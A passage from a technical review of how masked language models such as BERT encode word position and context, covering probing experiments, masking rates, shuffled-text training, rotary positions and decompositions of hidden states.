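Chi and colleagues confirmed that positions can be recovered without word meaning. They fed random vectors into an untrained model with frozen weights and causal attention, and a small classifier could recover the positions. After full training on text, the lowest layer still had nearly the predicted variances, but the higher layers' variances differed from the predictions. The derivation of these predictions assumes that all tokens differ, but text repeats tokens.

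### How far the number of masks explains the contrast

Lasri and colleagues object that the two kinds of model had different tasks. A next-word model predicts one token at a time, while a masked model predicts many missing tokens at once. They argue that both might do well without positions if only one token were missing.

A rough calculation supports part of this objection. If training masked the usual 15% of tokens, a sequence of 128 tokens had about 19 masks. Being unable to tell 19 masks apart can multiply perplexity by at most 19. The measured factor is 36, so the remaining factor of at least 1.9 must come from losing the order of the visible words or from poor training. The number of masks could therefore account for most of the increase in perplexity on a logarithmic scale.

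The other part of the objection, that next-word prediction is easy without information about order, is less convincing because shuffling the earlier words hurt the model's predictions. This reliance on order supports the explanation from causal attention. A next-word model also has an advantage over a masked model because it predicts from the hidden state of the last visible word, so it always has access to the word just before the gap. A masked model without positions has no information about which visible words are next to the gap, even if there is only one gap.

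A direct test would hide a single word from a masked model trained on English without positions. Haviv and colleagues report only the overall perplexity, and the artificial sentences are so short that the other words nearly determine their own order. In a 128-token passage, the other words could be arranged around the gap in far more ways.

### What this means for inputs with one visible word

Reconstruction probing uses sentences that are almost entirely masked. A 20-token sentence with one visible word, for example, has 19 masks. Telling these masks apart can raise an ideal predictor's average log probability by up to ln 19, or about 2.9. With only one mask, there is nothing to tell apart, so the gain is zero. The contribution of position that Kim and colleagues measured therefore includes a part that disappears when the rest of the sentence is visible.

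By the same reasoning, in a fully masked sentence known to have 20 tokens, learning a gap's position can raise an ideal predictor's average log probability by at most ln 20, or 3.0. BERT's measured gains from position were up to about 10 in log odds, which are nearly the same as log probabilities for improbable words. The excess is further evidence that the already trained BERT predicts poorly when its inputs lack position embeddings.

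Positions can still matter in ordinary sentences when they help little in telling gaps apart, because they also give the order of the visible words. In "the dogs near my house [MASK] hairy", the missing word is "are", but a model given the same words without their order can't determine whether "dogs" or "house" is the subject. The share of position depends on both effects. As more words are revealed, positions help less in telling gaps apart and more in showing how the visible words are arranged.

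The training mask rate also changes the balance. Wettig, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Should You Mask 15% in Masked Language Modeling?*, trained models of BERT-large size on English. Perplexity was 17.7 with 15% of the tokens masked, 69.4 with 40% and 1,141.4 with 80%. All of these models had positions, so positions compensate for missing words far less in natural English than in the artificial language. The perplexity at 80% is even higher than the estimate of 800 for token frequencies alone, although the comparison is rough because the text and tokenizer differ.

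Despite this, the model trained with 80% masking scored 80.8% on MNLI after further training on the task, compared with 84.2% for the model trained with 15%. Wettig and colleagues suggest that such a model resembles a skip-gram model with position information added. Skip-gram is an older method that learns word vectors by predicting words from others nearby. A model trained with 80% masking would be better prepared than BERT for the sparse inputs of reconstruction probing.

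A masking rate of 40% gave the best results overall for large models. Lasri and colleagues see this as support for the idea that more masking could make models learn more about structure. But a higher masking rate both hides more context and gives the model more words to predict. When Wettig and colleagues varied these separately, hiding less and predicting more both helped. With predictions on 40% of the tokens, MNLI accuracy was 84.5% when the input hid 40%, 85.7% when it hid 20% and 86.9% when it hid 5%. Heavier masking therefore helped because the model made more predictions, even though hiding more context lowered accuracy. Neither study measured how the contribution of position changes with the masking rate in English.

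### Training on shuffled text

Another way to remove word order is to keep the position embeddings but shuffle the words in the training text. Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, trained versions of RoBERTa-base on 16 gigabytes of books and Wikipedia. For one version, they shuffled the words within each sentence so that no word stayed in its place. For another, they shuffled words within stretches of up to 512 tokens. A third version had no position embeddings but was trained on unshuffled text.

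They then trained each model further on classification tasks with normal word order. The table gives accuracy in percent on three of them. In QNLI, the model decides whether a sentence answers a question, and in PAWS, it decides whether two sentences that share most of their words are paraphrases.

| First stage of training | QNLI | MNLI | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal text | 92.5 | 86.1 | 94.5 |
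| Shuffled within sentences | 89.1 | 82.6 | 89.7 |
| Shuffled within 512 tokens | 85.0 | 77.6 | 77.3 |
| Normal text, no positions | 77.6 | 63.4 | 57.2 |
| None (random weights) | 62.2 | 65.7 | 56.6 |

Shuffling the words within each sentence of the training text lowered scores by only 3.3 points on average across the tasks measured by accuracy. Sinha and colleagues conclude that much of a masked model's usefulness comes from learning which words occur together. The model without positions did much worse, even though its training text was not shuffled. On MNLI and PAWS it scored about the same as a model with random weights.

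That comparison doesn't quite isolate the effect of the first stage of training. The models trained on shuffled text still had position embeddings, so they could learn about word order from the tasks. The model without positions had none in the second stage either, so no amount of task training could teach it to detect that two paraphrases differ in order. Its low PAWS score may reflect the task more than what it learned from books and Wikipedia.

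The model without positions was also poor at language modelling. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text was the highest of all the main versions, higher even than that of a model trained on words drawn at random according to their frequency. This is surprising, because a model without positions can still learn frequencies. The random text may partly explain this, because it kept the pieces of split words and the parts of names together, so a model with positions could learn to complete them. It is also possible that training went badly.

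Abdou, Ravishankar and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, found that the shuffled text still contained some information about word order. The words were shuffled before the tokenizer split them into pieces, so "flight" still came directly before "##less". Short sentences also kept some original word pairs by chance. Even when the researchers shuffled after the split, sentence length still provided some information about order, because some words are more frequent in short sentences.

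A simple classifier predicted from two words' final hidden states which word came first in a normal sentence. After training on 10,000 examples, it was right 80.4% of the time for the model trained on normal text, 71.8% for the model trained on shuffled sentences and 50.2%, about chance, for the model without positions. The model trained on shuffled sentences had therefore learned to use position embeddings in a way that carried over to normal sentences.

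The gap was also wider on six harder tasks, which Abdou and colleagues consider more sensitive to context. Training on text with words shuffled within sentences lowered scores by 8.1 points on average, and training without positions lowered them by 19.8. In one of these tasks, WinoGrande, the model must choose which of two possible people or things a word refers to. Training on shuffled text lowered accuracy on this task from 62.9% to 55.7%.

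In a test without further training, Sinha and colleagues masked a verb in sentences where another noun separates it from its subject, and compared the probabilities of the singular and plural forms. The normal model gave the correct form the higher probability in 91.2% of cases, and the model trained on shuffled sentences did so in 59.0%, where chance is 50%. Knowledge of word order clearly matters here, even though only one word of the English sentence is masked. The near-equality that Lasri and colleagues found with one mask is therefore an average over their artificial language and does not hold for every word in English.

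### Shifting the position numbers

The agreement test shows that word order is useful, but not whether a model needs absolute positions, such as "fifth token", or only relative ones, such as "two places after the subject". Sinha, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2022), in *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings*, tested this by shifting the position numbers of whole sentences. With a shift of 100, the words of a sentence receive the embeddings for positions 101, 102, 103 and so on. The distances between the words stay the same, so a model that uses only relative positions should be unaffected.

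They compared the perplexities of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences from BLiMP, a collection of near-identical sentence pairs. RoBERTa largely kept its ability to give the grammatical sentence the lower perplexity when the sentences were shifted by up to 300 places. GPT-2 and OPT, which predict the next word, and BART, which is trained to repair damaged text, did much worse on shifted sentences. In GPT-2, more than 70% of the sentences had their lowest perplexity when they started at the normal position.

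RoBERTa's training may explain its stability. Its developers packed several sentences into one long sequence, so a sentence could start almost anywhere. A gap's absolute position was therefore a poor guide to its place in its own sentence. This could also be one reason Kim and colleagues found smaller gains from position in RoBERTa than in BERT.

All models did poorly on shifted sentences until the researchers kept the classification token in its usual first position and put an end-of-sentence marker before the shifted sentence. When they further trained the models on classification tasks with one shift and tested them with another, scores fell for every model, including RoBERTa. A model that uses mostly relative positions after its first training can therefore come to depend on absolute positions after further training.

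Developers can counteract this during training. *SHAPE* (2021) describes shifting all positions in each training example by a random amount, so that only the distances between tokens stay reliable.

### Rotary positions

*Beyond Sequence Order* (Riaz, Kim and Surdeanu, 2026) describes how rotary encoders such as ModernBERT, which have no position embedding to remove, rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position.

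Suppose a query and a key are two-dimensional vectors of length 1 that point in the same direction, and each place in the sequence rotates them by another 30 degrees. A query at position 5 turns by 150 degrees and a key at position 3 by 90, so their dot product is the cosine of the difference, cos 60°, or 0.5. At positions 105 and 103 the difference is again 60 degrees, so the product is the same. Real attention heads have many pairs of dimensions, each with its own angle per place. The attention score therefore depends on the content of the two tokens and the distance between them. Shifting all positions by the same amount doesn't change the score, so the test of Sinha and colleagues doesn't apply to models with relative positions.

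Rotary position encoding also changes what reconstruction probing would measure. Rotation changes the queries and keys, and so the attention weights, but not the values that attention averages. In a fully masked input without special tokens, all the values are identical, so their average is the same whatever the weights. The model therefore gives every gap the same probabilities, even with rotation switched on. The contribution of position with no word visible would be exactly zero in any such model, whatever it had learned about word order. Start and end tokens would break this symmetry because the gaps lie at different distances from them.

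With one word visible, rotation could make a difference, since the word can get more weight at a gap next to it than at a distant gap. But switching rotation off in a trained model would again create an unfamiliar input, because it is equivalent to putting all tokens at distance zero from each other. In training, a token is at distance zero only from itself.

Recent work varies how encoders receive positions but tends not to remove them. In *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders*, Lequeu, Barboule and Piwowarski (2026) trained four six-layer masked encoders on the same 22 billion tokens. One used rotary position embeddings, one learned position embeddings, one learned attention adjustments for each range of distances between tokens, and one used a new design that keeps position and meaning in separate parts of the hidden state.

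On GLUE, a collection of language understanding tasks, rotation and learned embeddings both averaged 0.79, compared with 0.78 for the new design and 0.75 for the distance adjustments alone. On a test of finding answers in a passage, rotation scored 0.86 and learned embeddings 0.82. All four models received word positions, in different forms, so the scores don't measure how much worse a model without positions would be.

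Lequeu and colleagues also note that relative and rotary methods use position during attention without leaving a lasting position vector in the hidden states. They cite a 2026 study in which Gu and colleagues report that many attention heads work well without any position signal.

*Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (2024) reports a partial ablation in which ModernBERT's developers rotated 50%, 75% or 100% of each attention head's dimensions. The unrotated dimensions compare the content of two tokens without regard to distance. Lower percentages gave only minimally better results, and the developers kept 100% because the trials were much smaller than the final training run. Half of the dimensions can evidently carry enough position information for these tests. Repeating the experiment of Lasri and colleagues on a current model would require training a masked encoder with no rotated dimensions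 and varying the number of masks. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this.

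## Splitting the hidden state by position, context and component

Reconstruction probing leaves out parts of the input, so the model processes inputs unlike those it was trained on. Researchers can avoid this problem by running the model on ordinary text and splitting each hidden state into vectors that add up to it exactly. One method uses averages over many passages to separate the effect of a token's position from the effect of the surrounding passage. Another calculates how much of the hidden state came from each component of the model, such as attention. With either method, a vector that makes up much of a hidden state may have little influence on the predicted word.

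### Averages over positions and passages

Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, ran several models on thousands of passages of equal length. If h(c, t) is the hidden state at position t of passage c after a given layer, they write

h(c, t) = μ + pos(t) + ctx(c) + resid(c, t).

The global mean μ is the average of all hidden states. The position vector pos(t) is the average hidden state at position t over all passages, minus μ. The context vector ctx(c) is the average hidden state in passage c over all positions, minus μ. The remainder, resid(c, t), is the hidden state minus these three vectors. Statisticians use the same split in a two-way analysis of variance.

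An invented example with two passages, two positions and two-dimensional hidden states shows the arithmetic.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage A | (7, 6) | (1, 4) | (4, 5) |
| Passage B | (5, −2) | (3, 0) | (4, −1) |
| Average | (6, 2) | (2, 2) | (4, 2) |

The global mean is (4, 2). The position vector for position 1 is (6, 2) − (4, 2) = (2, 0), and the context vector for passage A is (4, 5) − (4, 2) = (0, 3). The first hidden state therefore splits into

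(7, 6) = (4, 2) + (2, 0) + (0, 3) + (1, 1).

The remainder of (1, 1) is the combined effect of the position and the passage beyond the sum of their separate effects. It is an interaction like the one between identity and position in reconstruction probing.

"Context" has a narrower meaning here than in the other experiments. A context vector is an average over a whole passage, so it mostly reflects the topic. In BERT, context vectors from the same cluster of documents had an average cosine of 0.26, against 0.13 for different clusters. The identity of a single word mostly disappears from both the position and context averages and ends up in the remainder, along with information from neighbouring words. Song and Zhong report that the remainder is not negligible and contains information about individual tokens, but they did not study it thoroughly. Their method therefore isolates position but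 doesn't separate word identity from contextualisation.

The position vectors may also contain other information besides traces of the position embeddings, because the average includes anything that typically differs between positions. The BERT passages had 512 tokens, so position 300 could fall anywhere in a sentence. The vectors mainly describe a token's place in a long passage, whereas Kim and colleagues used single sentences.

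### How large the position part is

Song and Zhong measure the size of the position vectors by their relative norm, which is their operator norm divided by that of the hidden states after subtracting μ. The operator norm measures how large a set of vectors is along the direction where it is largest. In the example, the position vectors are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), and each occurs twice. The squares of their first coordinates add up to 16, so their operator norm is √16 = 4. The four hidden states, after subtracting μ, have an operator norm of about 6.4, so the relative norm is 0.63.

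The relative norm isn't a percentage of the hidden state. Once the mean is subtracted from the four hidden states in the example, their squared lengths add up to 60, and position accounts for 16 of that, or 27%. The relative norm is higher because it uses only the strongest direction of each set.

The table gives averages over the layers for web pages from OpenWebText. The estimated rank is roughly the number of independent directions that the position vectors occupy, apart from noise.

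| Model | Position information | Relative norm of position | Estimated rank | Cosine between position and context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | learned embeddings | 0.84 | 11.4 | 0.051 |
| BERT | learned embeddings | 0.78 | 12.5 | 0.046 |
| BLOOM | ALiBi | 0.30 | 10.2 | 0.158 |
| Llama 2 | rotation | 0.14 | 9.4 | 0.190 |

BERT's position vectors are large but occupy only about 12.5 of its 768 dimensions. Those of Llama 2, a next-word model with 7 billion parameters, are much smaller relative to its hidden states. The two models that add learned position embeddings to the input have the highest values, which suggests that how a model receives positions matters. However, the models also differ in size, training text and, in BERT's case, training task.

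Lequeu and colleagues' comparison is cleaner because their encoders were trained on the same text. They report that rotation and learned distance adjustments only weakly encode a document's large-scale structure. Llama 2's relative norm rises from 0.04 at the input, where the model has no position vectors, to 0.15 after the first layer. Some of this rise may come from causal attention, which can supply position information on its own.

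In BERT, position and context vectors are nearly at right angles, so a hidden state can contain both with little interference. Song and Zhong use the split to examine attention as well. Before the softmax, the attention score between two tokens is the product of one hidden state, a weight matrix W and the other hidden state. If p is the position part of a state and r is the rest, leaving out the global mean, the score becomes

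(p + r) W (p′ + r′) = pWp′ + pWr′ + rWp′ + rWr′.

In examples from GPT-2, the term with two position parts largely determined attention to neighbouring tokens, while the term with two non-position parts determined attention to identical tokens. A part's effect on attention is better evidence of its role than its length is, because attention is a later computation that uses the part. Song and Zhong show such examples for GPT-2 and BLOOM but not for BERT.

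*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) describes a newer algorithm that divides the hidden state into groups of directions without requiring researchers to choose the categories in advance. The researchers then interpret the groups by looking at examples. In the fourth layer of one model, a 32-dimensional group appeared to represent position, and two 64-dimensional groups appeared to represent the previous token and repetition in the text. Two other groups had no clear interpretation.

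### Position in BERT's later layers

BERT's relative norm on OpenWebText averages 0.78 across layers, but it rises from 0.47 at the input to 0.98 after layer 5, then drops to 0.60 after layer 12. A value of 0.98 means that position accounts for at least 95% of the variation along some direction, and that the hidden states vary almost as much along that direction as along any other. GPT-2's relative norm falls much lower, to 0.08 at the last layer, perhaps because position is no longer useful to the prediction head.

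Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2021), in *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, reached a seemingly opposite result. They trained a linear classifier to predict a token's position in a movie-review sentence from the token's hidden state. The classifier was almost always right for the lowest three layers of BERT-base and RoBERTa-base, but its accuracy fell gradually in higher layers, more in BERT than in RoBERTa.

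Both results can hold because the classifier had to identify the exact position, while a high relative norm requires only one strong direction. Song and Zhong also report a second estimate of rank that gives more weight to the strongest directions. In BERT, it falls from 9.2 at the input to 3.5 after layer 5 and 2.2 after layer 12. Two or three strong directions may show that a token is near the end of a passage without distinguishing the 480th token from the 481st.

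The results of Lequeu and colleagues fit this explanation. In their encoder with separate streams for position and meaning, the vectors for absolute position formed a two-dimensional shape that changes slowly from one position to the next and follows the structure of the document. When they mixed absolute positions into the hidden state, as BERT does, this structure disappeared in the final layers. They attribute this to pressure from the masked-word task.

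Luo and colleagues also found single dimensions with extreme values throughout BERT and RoBERTa. In BERT-base, dimension 557 had the lowest value in 96.6% of about 3.7 million hidden states. Only the position embedding for the first position, which is always the classification token's, has a similar extreme value. The researchers propose that layer normalisation, which applies the same learned scales to every token, reproduces this value at the other positions.

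They then trained RoBERTa-base from scratch twice, once with position embeddings and once without. Only the model with position embeddings developed an extreme dimension, which ties the extreme values to those embeddings. However, the model without them also predicted far worse, with a perplexity of 354.0 against 4.3, so poor training could have contributed to the difference.

A value that comes from a position embedding doesn't necessarily carry position information. Luo and colleagues point out that the extreme values vary little between tokens, so in the split by averages they belong to the global mean, not to the position vectors. BERT's extreme dimension contributed more to the position classifier than any other, with contribution measured as the dimension's value times its weight. But the classifier had no bias terms, and a large, almost constant value can act as a bias, so a high contribution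 is weak evidence that the dimension helps distinguish positions.

The extreme dimensions also had little effect on later tasks, although one or two of them can dominate a comparison of whole vectors. Setting them to zero in BERT lowered the accuracy of a simple classifier for positive and negative movie reviews from 85.9% to 85.4%. In RoBERTa, accuracy rose slightly, from 88.4% to 88.7%. Before this change, the hidden states of random words in RoBERTa had an average cosine above 0.5 in all layers after the first. Afterwards, the average was close to zero.

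These results come from text without masks. For masked tokens, Schuster and Hegelich compared three networks, which were given position, parts of speech in order, or the surrounding words without their order. On the scale where 1 is perfect, parts of speech explained more of the variation along the two main directions than the unordered words did, by 0.21 on average, and more than position alone did, by 0.40. The unordered words therefore explained more than position by about 0.19. Position affects the hidden states of masked tokens, but less than the surrounding words do.

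Some groups of masked tokens had simple explanations. In two collections of tweets, masked tokens that ended a sentence formed a separate group in BERT's last layer, whether or not punctuation followed. In another dataset, where the masked tokens all referred to a person, those followed by an apostrophe formed their own group in layer 6. In that layer, parts of speech explained 88% of the variation along the main directions, while the unordered words explained very little. Schuster and Hegelich warn that these kinds of information often overlap, so a good match with one of them doesn't prove that BERT uses it.

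### An exact sum over components

Mickus, Paperno and Constant (2022), in *How to Dissect a Muppet*, split the hidden state by the component that produced each part. A sublayer of BERT takes a vector x, adds its own output S(x) and normalises the sum:

new x = g ⊙ (x + S(x) − m) / s + b.

This is the same kind of normalisation as in the prediction head, with learned scales g and biases b. Since S(x) enters by addition, one can follow each sublayer's output through the later normalisations and sort everything in the final hidden state e into four terms:

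e = i + h + f + c.

The input term i comes from the token's static, position and segment embeddings. The term h contains the outputs of all the attention sublayers, and f those of all the feed-forward sublayers, both without biases. The term c collects the biases and the subtracted means. Mickus and colleagues checked that the four terms add up to BERT's hidden states to within 0.0000001.

Each term includes the rescaling that it undergoes on its way to the last layer. For the input vector x₀, this gives

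i = (product of all g) / (product of all s) ⊙ x₀.

If each of the 24 sublayers multiplied the input vector by 0.9, about 8% of its original length would remain at the end (0.9²⁴ ≈ 0.08). The term can shrink this way even if no sublayer removes anything from it.

To compare the terms, Mickus and colleagues define the importance of a term t as its dot product with the whole hidden state, divided by the squared length of the hidden state:

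importance of t = (e · t) / (e · e).

An invented hidden state e = (3, 4) is the sum of i = (1, 0), h = (0, 2), f = (3, 1) and c = (−1, 1). Its squared length is 25, so the importances are 3/25, 8/25, 13/25 and 1/25, or 0.12, 0.32, 0.52 and 0.04. Importances always add up to 1. A term's importance depends on both its length and how closely its direction matches that of e, so c has a lower importance than i even though it is longer. A term at right angles to e has zero importance however long it is, and a term that points away from e has negative importance.

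The researchers applied this measure to BERT-base on 10,000 English sentences from the proceedings of the European Parliament. The input term dominates in the first layers but falls to 0.045 by the last. The attention term averages no more than 0.3 in any layer, while the feed-forward term is at least 0.4 in most layers. The biases account for up to 23% of the final hidden state and are the largest term in layer 11. All possible bias terms lie in a space of 50 dimensions, or 6.5% of the total, so they push the hidden states towards one region. This may partly explain why BERT's hidden states tend to point in similar directions.

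The feed-forward term has a built-in advantage in this comparison because each layer applies its feed-forward sublayer after attention, so the feed-forward output passes through one fewer normalisation than the attention output. The shares can also change with further training. The input and bias terms had much lower shares in two fine-tuned versions of BERT, one trained to recognise names and one to answer questions, than in the original.

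### Why the sum doesn't separate causes

The terms sum exactly to the final vector, but each term depends on the others, partly because of normalisation. Suppose the input vector is (2, −2), with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. If attention adds nothing, normalisation divides the vector by 2 and leaves an input term of (1, −1). If attention adds (2, −2), the sum is (4, −4) and its standard deviation is 4, so the same input leaves a term of (0.5, −0.5), half as large as before.

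The bias term c shows this dependence in real data. BERT's biases are the same for every token, but c also includes the subtracted means, and the scaling factors change from token to token. The term can therefore carry information about the word, which biases alone could not. A classifier that Mickus and colleagues trained on c alone predicted the correct token in 9.7% of cases, compared with about 6% for always answering "the", the most common token.

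Attention weights create a similar dependence. The term h is a weighted sum of vectors from other positions, but the weights come from queries and keys, which the model computes from complete hidden states. Changing the input, feed-forward or bias part of a state can therefore change what attention adds in the next layer.

The feed-forward term is the hardest to divide further. If a feed-forward sublayer were linear, its output for a sum of inputs would be the sum of its outputs for each input, and one could trace each word's contribution through it. Mickus and colleagues tested how close BERT's feed-forward sublayers are to linear by fitting the best linear map from each sublayer's inputs to its outputs, using almost 900,000 tokens. The maps left 30% to 60% of the variance unexplained, depending on the layer. They therefore regard the feed-forward term as the main remaining black box in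 the sum.

### Which terms predict the masked word

Mickus and colleagues also tested which terms are enough to recover the target tokens. They chose 15% of the tokens in their sentences as targets and treated them as in BERT's training. They then passed single terms and sums of terms to BERT's output projection, and trained new linear classifiers on the same vectors. The table gives the percentage of correct first guesses, averaged over five runs for the new classifiers.

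| Terms kept | BERT's own output projection | New classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 3.1 | 15.1 |
| Attention | 39.6 | 49.3 |
| Feed-forward | 1.4 | 53.8 |
| Biases | 4.4 | 9.7 |
| Attention and feed-forward | 22.2 | 55.5 |
| Feed-forward and biases | 48.8 | 53.7 |
| All except biases | 32.5 | 55.5 |
| All except input | 57.2 | 55.5 |
| All four | 57.3 | 55.7 |

The result for the feed-forward term depends heavily on the test. Using this term alone, BERT's own projection reaches 1.4% accuracy, while a new classifier reaches 53.8% with the same vectors. The term therefore contains information that BERT's projection can use only in combination with other terms, especially the biases. Removing the biases from the full hidden state lowers accuracy by about 25 percentage points with BERT's projection and by only 0.2 with a new classifier. Like the removal of position embeddings in reconstruction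 probing, this ablation mostly measures how badly a trained component performs on vectors of a kind it never received in training.

The attention and feed-forward terms also contain much of the same information. Adding the feed-forward term to attention raises the new classifier's accuracy by 6.2 points, while adding attention to the feed-forward term raises it by only 1.7. Despite this small gain, BERT needs attention, because a feed-forward sublayer at a masked position can use other words only after attention has brought in information about them. Without attention, the 53.8% would fall to what the model can guess from [MASK] and a position.

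A classifier could reach almost all of the input term's 15.1% accuracy without any information about context or position. A tenth of the targets kept their own static embedding, so the classifier could recognise them. If it got all of these right and answered "the" at every masked position, its accuracy would be 10% plus 6% of the masked 80%, or 14.8%. The position embeddings in the input term therefore seem to add very little that helps a linear classifier pick the most likely word. Smaller changes in probability, such as those Kim and colleagues measured, could still occur without changing the first guess.

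The ranking of the terms also depends on the task. When Mickus and colleagues trained classifiers to identify the sense of an ambiguous word, the attention term did best of the single terms at 66.7%, compared with 64.6% for the feed-forward term and 66.0% for the whole hidden state. Always choosing the most frequent sense would be correct in 57% of cases.

### A small input term and a large role for input embeddings

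The input share of 4.5% is compatible with the finding of Kim and colleagues that static and position embeddings supply most of the gain in reconstruction probing, because the two results concern different tokens. The 4.5% is what remains of a token's own input vector in that token's final hidden state, whereas reconstruction probing measures how the embedding of a visible token changes the prediction at another, masked position.

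In "my dog is [MASK]", the input term at the masked position contains nothing about "dog". When attention copies information from "dog" to the masked position, it counts toward the attention term, even if it comes directly from the static embedding of "dog". When a feed-forward sublayer then processes this information, its output counts toward the feed-forward term.

In a single-layer model, the masked position can attend only to the input vectors of the visible words, because no earlier layer has contextualised them. All the model's information about these words when it fills the gap therefore comes from their static and position embeddings. Yet the input term at the gap contains none of this information, so its share could shrink to almost zero without losing anything about "dog". The input share can therefore be as low as 4.5% even when static embeddings supply nearly all the useful information.

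However, the sum over components isn't enough to confirm that they do. The attention term is a sum over all the tokens that the masked position attends to, so one can separate the part that comes from "dog". But after the first layer, this part comes from a hidden state of "dog" that already includes feed-forward outputs. Tracing it back to the static embedding of "dog" would mean dividing those outputs between their inputs, which can't be done exactly, because the feed-forward sublayers are not linear.

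### A share of the vector and a share of the prediction

Even at a single position, a part of the hidden state can be large without affecting which word scores highest. Suppose that the final hidden state is the sum of a = (10, 0) and b = (0, 1), and that the prediction head multiplies it directly by the embeddings (1, 1) for "hairy" and (1, −1) for "brown". By the importance measure of Mickus and colleagues, a makes up 99% of the hidden state and b 1%. The scores are 11 for "hairy" and 9 for "brown". Part a adds 10 to both scores, so the difference of 2 comes entirely from b. That difference makes "hairy" about 7 times as likely as "brown".

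A part's effect on the choice between two words depends on its dot product with the difference between their embeddings, here (0, 2). BERT's actual head first transforms the hidden state, which makes the calculation harder, but a part's size is still different from its effect on the choice of word. The relative norm of 0.78 for position and the 23% share for the biases therefore describe the vectors, not how much they change the odds of any word.

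Later work on next-word models has looked for the small parts of the hidden state that matter most for the output. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) describes a split of the hidden state into four orthogonal parts, tested on ten instruction-tuned models. The three parts closest to the prediction together occupy less than 1% of the dimensions, and the fourth occupies the rest. These percentages count dimensions and don't measure the parts' lengths or their effects on the output, but they suggest that a measure of the whole vector can mostly reflect directions far from the prediction.

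Another approach is to follow each part through the rest of the model to see which words it promotes. *DePass* (2025) splits the hidden states at layer 15 of a multilingual model into a part that identifies the language and a part orthogonal to it, then carries both forward to the output. The second part consistently produced words that fit the facts, such as "Dutch" or "Holland", largely regardless of the input language. An equivalent experiment with BERT could carry the position part forward to a masked position and measure the change in the target word's log odds.

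### Rebuilding hidden states from features

In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) work in the opposite direction, trying to predict hidden states from known features of the text. They call this method an encoding probe. For BERT-base, they used about 180,000 tokens from transcribed audiobooks. The lexical features were 100-dimensional static word vectors from fastText, a separate model. The syntactic features included the word's part of speech, grammatical relation to its head, depth in the syntactic tree and position, as well as the length of the sentence.

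They fitted a linear regression from all the features to the hidden states of each layer, then removed one group of features and fitted it again. The measure is the unexplained variance on new data,

unexplained variance = 1 − R²,

where R² is the share of the variation in the hidden states that the regression reproduces. If removing the lexical features raised it from 0.5 to 0.7, for example, those features would account for 0.2 of the variance that the others can't replace. This avoids a weakness of ordinary classifiers, which can predict parts of speech simply because they recognise the words.

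In every layer of BERT, removing the lexical features increased the unexplained variance more than removing the syntactic ones. But removing the syntactic features also increased it, so word identity alone doesn't account for all the grammatical information in the hidden states. Shen and colleagues found similar patterns in RoBERTa and ModernBERT. ModernBERT uses rotary positions, and there is little other evidence that such a division carries over to an encoder that does.

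The ranking of the two groups is less certain than the finding that both contribute, because a group with more dimensions can explain more variance, whatever it represents. In a test on a speech model, the researchers reduced the word vectors from 100 dimensions to 25 and then 10, and the lexical contribution fell to about 57% and about 29% of its original size. They therefore advise caution when comparing different groups of features, and trust comparisons of the same group across models more.

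The syntactic group also mixes grammar with position, since it includes the word's place in the sentence and the sentence length. The two could easily be separated, because the fastText vectors explained only about 1% of the variation in word position. Shen and colleagues don't report the effect of removing only the place and length features, which would measure what position contributes beyond word identity and the other grammatical features.

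Their results also describe visible tokens rather than masked ones. A visible word's hidden state can keep much of the word's static embedding, so a large lexical contribution is unsurprising. At a masked position, the word's embedding is missing from the input, so any lexical contribution would have to come from neighbouring words. The regression had no features for the identity of those neighbours, so it leaves much of the information BERT draws from them unexplained.

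## Predictions when context words are hidden one at a time

Reconstruction probing starts from a row of masks and reveals one word. The opposite procedure starts from an ordinary sentence with only the target masked, then hides other words and records how the prediction changes. Its first inputs resemble BERT's training inputs, because two masks in a 16-token sentence make up about 12% of it. The model can also combine several visible words to predict the target, which it can't do when only one word is revealed.

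### Why revealing and hiding give different credit

Suppose the target is "dog" in "the [MASK] barked and pulled on its leash", and a researcher can hide "barked", "leash" or both. Either word is enough to suggest a dog. But in "two plus three is [MASK]", the target "five" depends on both "two" and "three", and neither helps much alone. The table gives invented log odds for the two targets.

| | "barked" and "leash" | "two" and "three" |
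|---|---|---|
| Both clues hidden | −4 | −4 |
| One clue visible | 2 | −4 |
| Both clues visible | 2 | 2 |
| Gain from revealing one clue first | 6 | 0 |
| Loss from hiding one clue of the pair | 0 | 6 |

Revealing one word at a time gives "barked" and "leash" 6 each, although together they add only 6. Hiding one word at a time gives them 0 each, because the other clue always remains. The results are reversed for "two" and "three", which get 0 each from revealing and 6 each from hiding. The interaction formula used for identity and position gives 2 − 2 − 2 − 4 = −6 for the first pair and 2 + 4 + 4 − 4 = 6 for the second.

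A model may use a word even if hiding it produces a score near zero, because another word in the sentence may supply the same information.

### How many words a prediction uses

Lai, Lalwani and Zhang (2020), in *Context Analysis for Pre-trained Masked Language Models*, hid words cumulatively. They trained BERT-base and a BiLSTM of similar size as masked language models on the same books and Wikipedia text. A BiLSTM is an older type of network that reads a sentence word by word in both directions. They tested both models on about 12,900 English sentences, averaging about 20 words, from blogs, emails, news, fiction and other sources.

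Each word of a sentence served as the target in turn. If the tokenizer had split a word, the researchers masked all its pieces and multiplied the pieces' probabilities. Their first procedure has three steps:

1. They mask the target and record the model's loss.
2. They try masking each visible context word and keep the mask that changes the target's probability least.
3. They repeat the second step until the loss has risen by 0.2, and count the words still visible as used.

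They chose 0.2 because the loss fluctuated by about 0.1 in either direction at the start. A rise of 0.2 in the loss multiplies the target's probability by *e*^−0.2, or about 0.82, so a probability that starts at 0.30 may fall to about 0.25.

In an invented example, "hairy" has a probability of 0.30 in "my dog is [MASK]". Hiding "my" alone lowers it to 0.29, hiding "dog" alone lowers it to 0.05, and hiding "is" alone lowers it to 0.12. The procedure hides "my", which raises the loss by 0.03. Hiding "is" as well would lower the probability to 0.11 and raise the loss by 1.0, so the procedure stops. The remaining words, "dog" and "is", count as used, so the model uses two thirds of the context.

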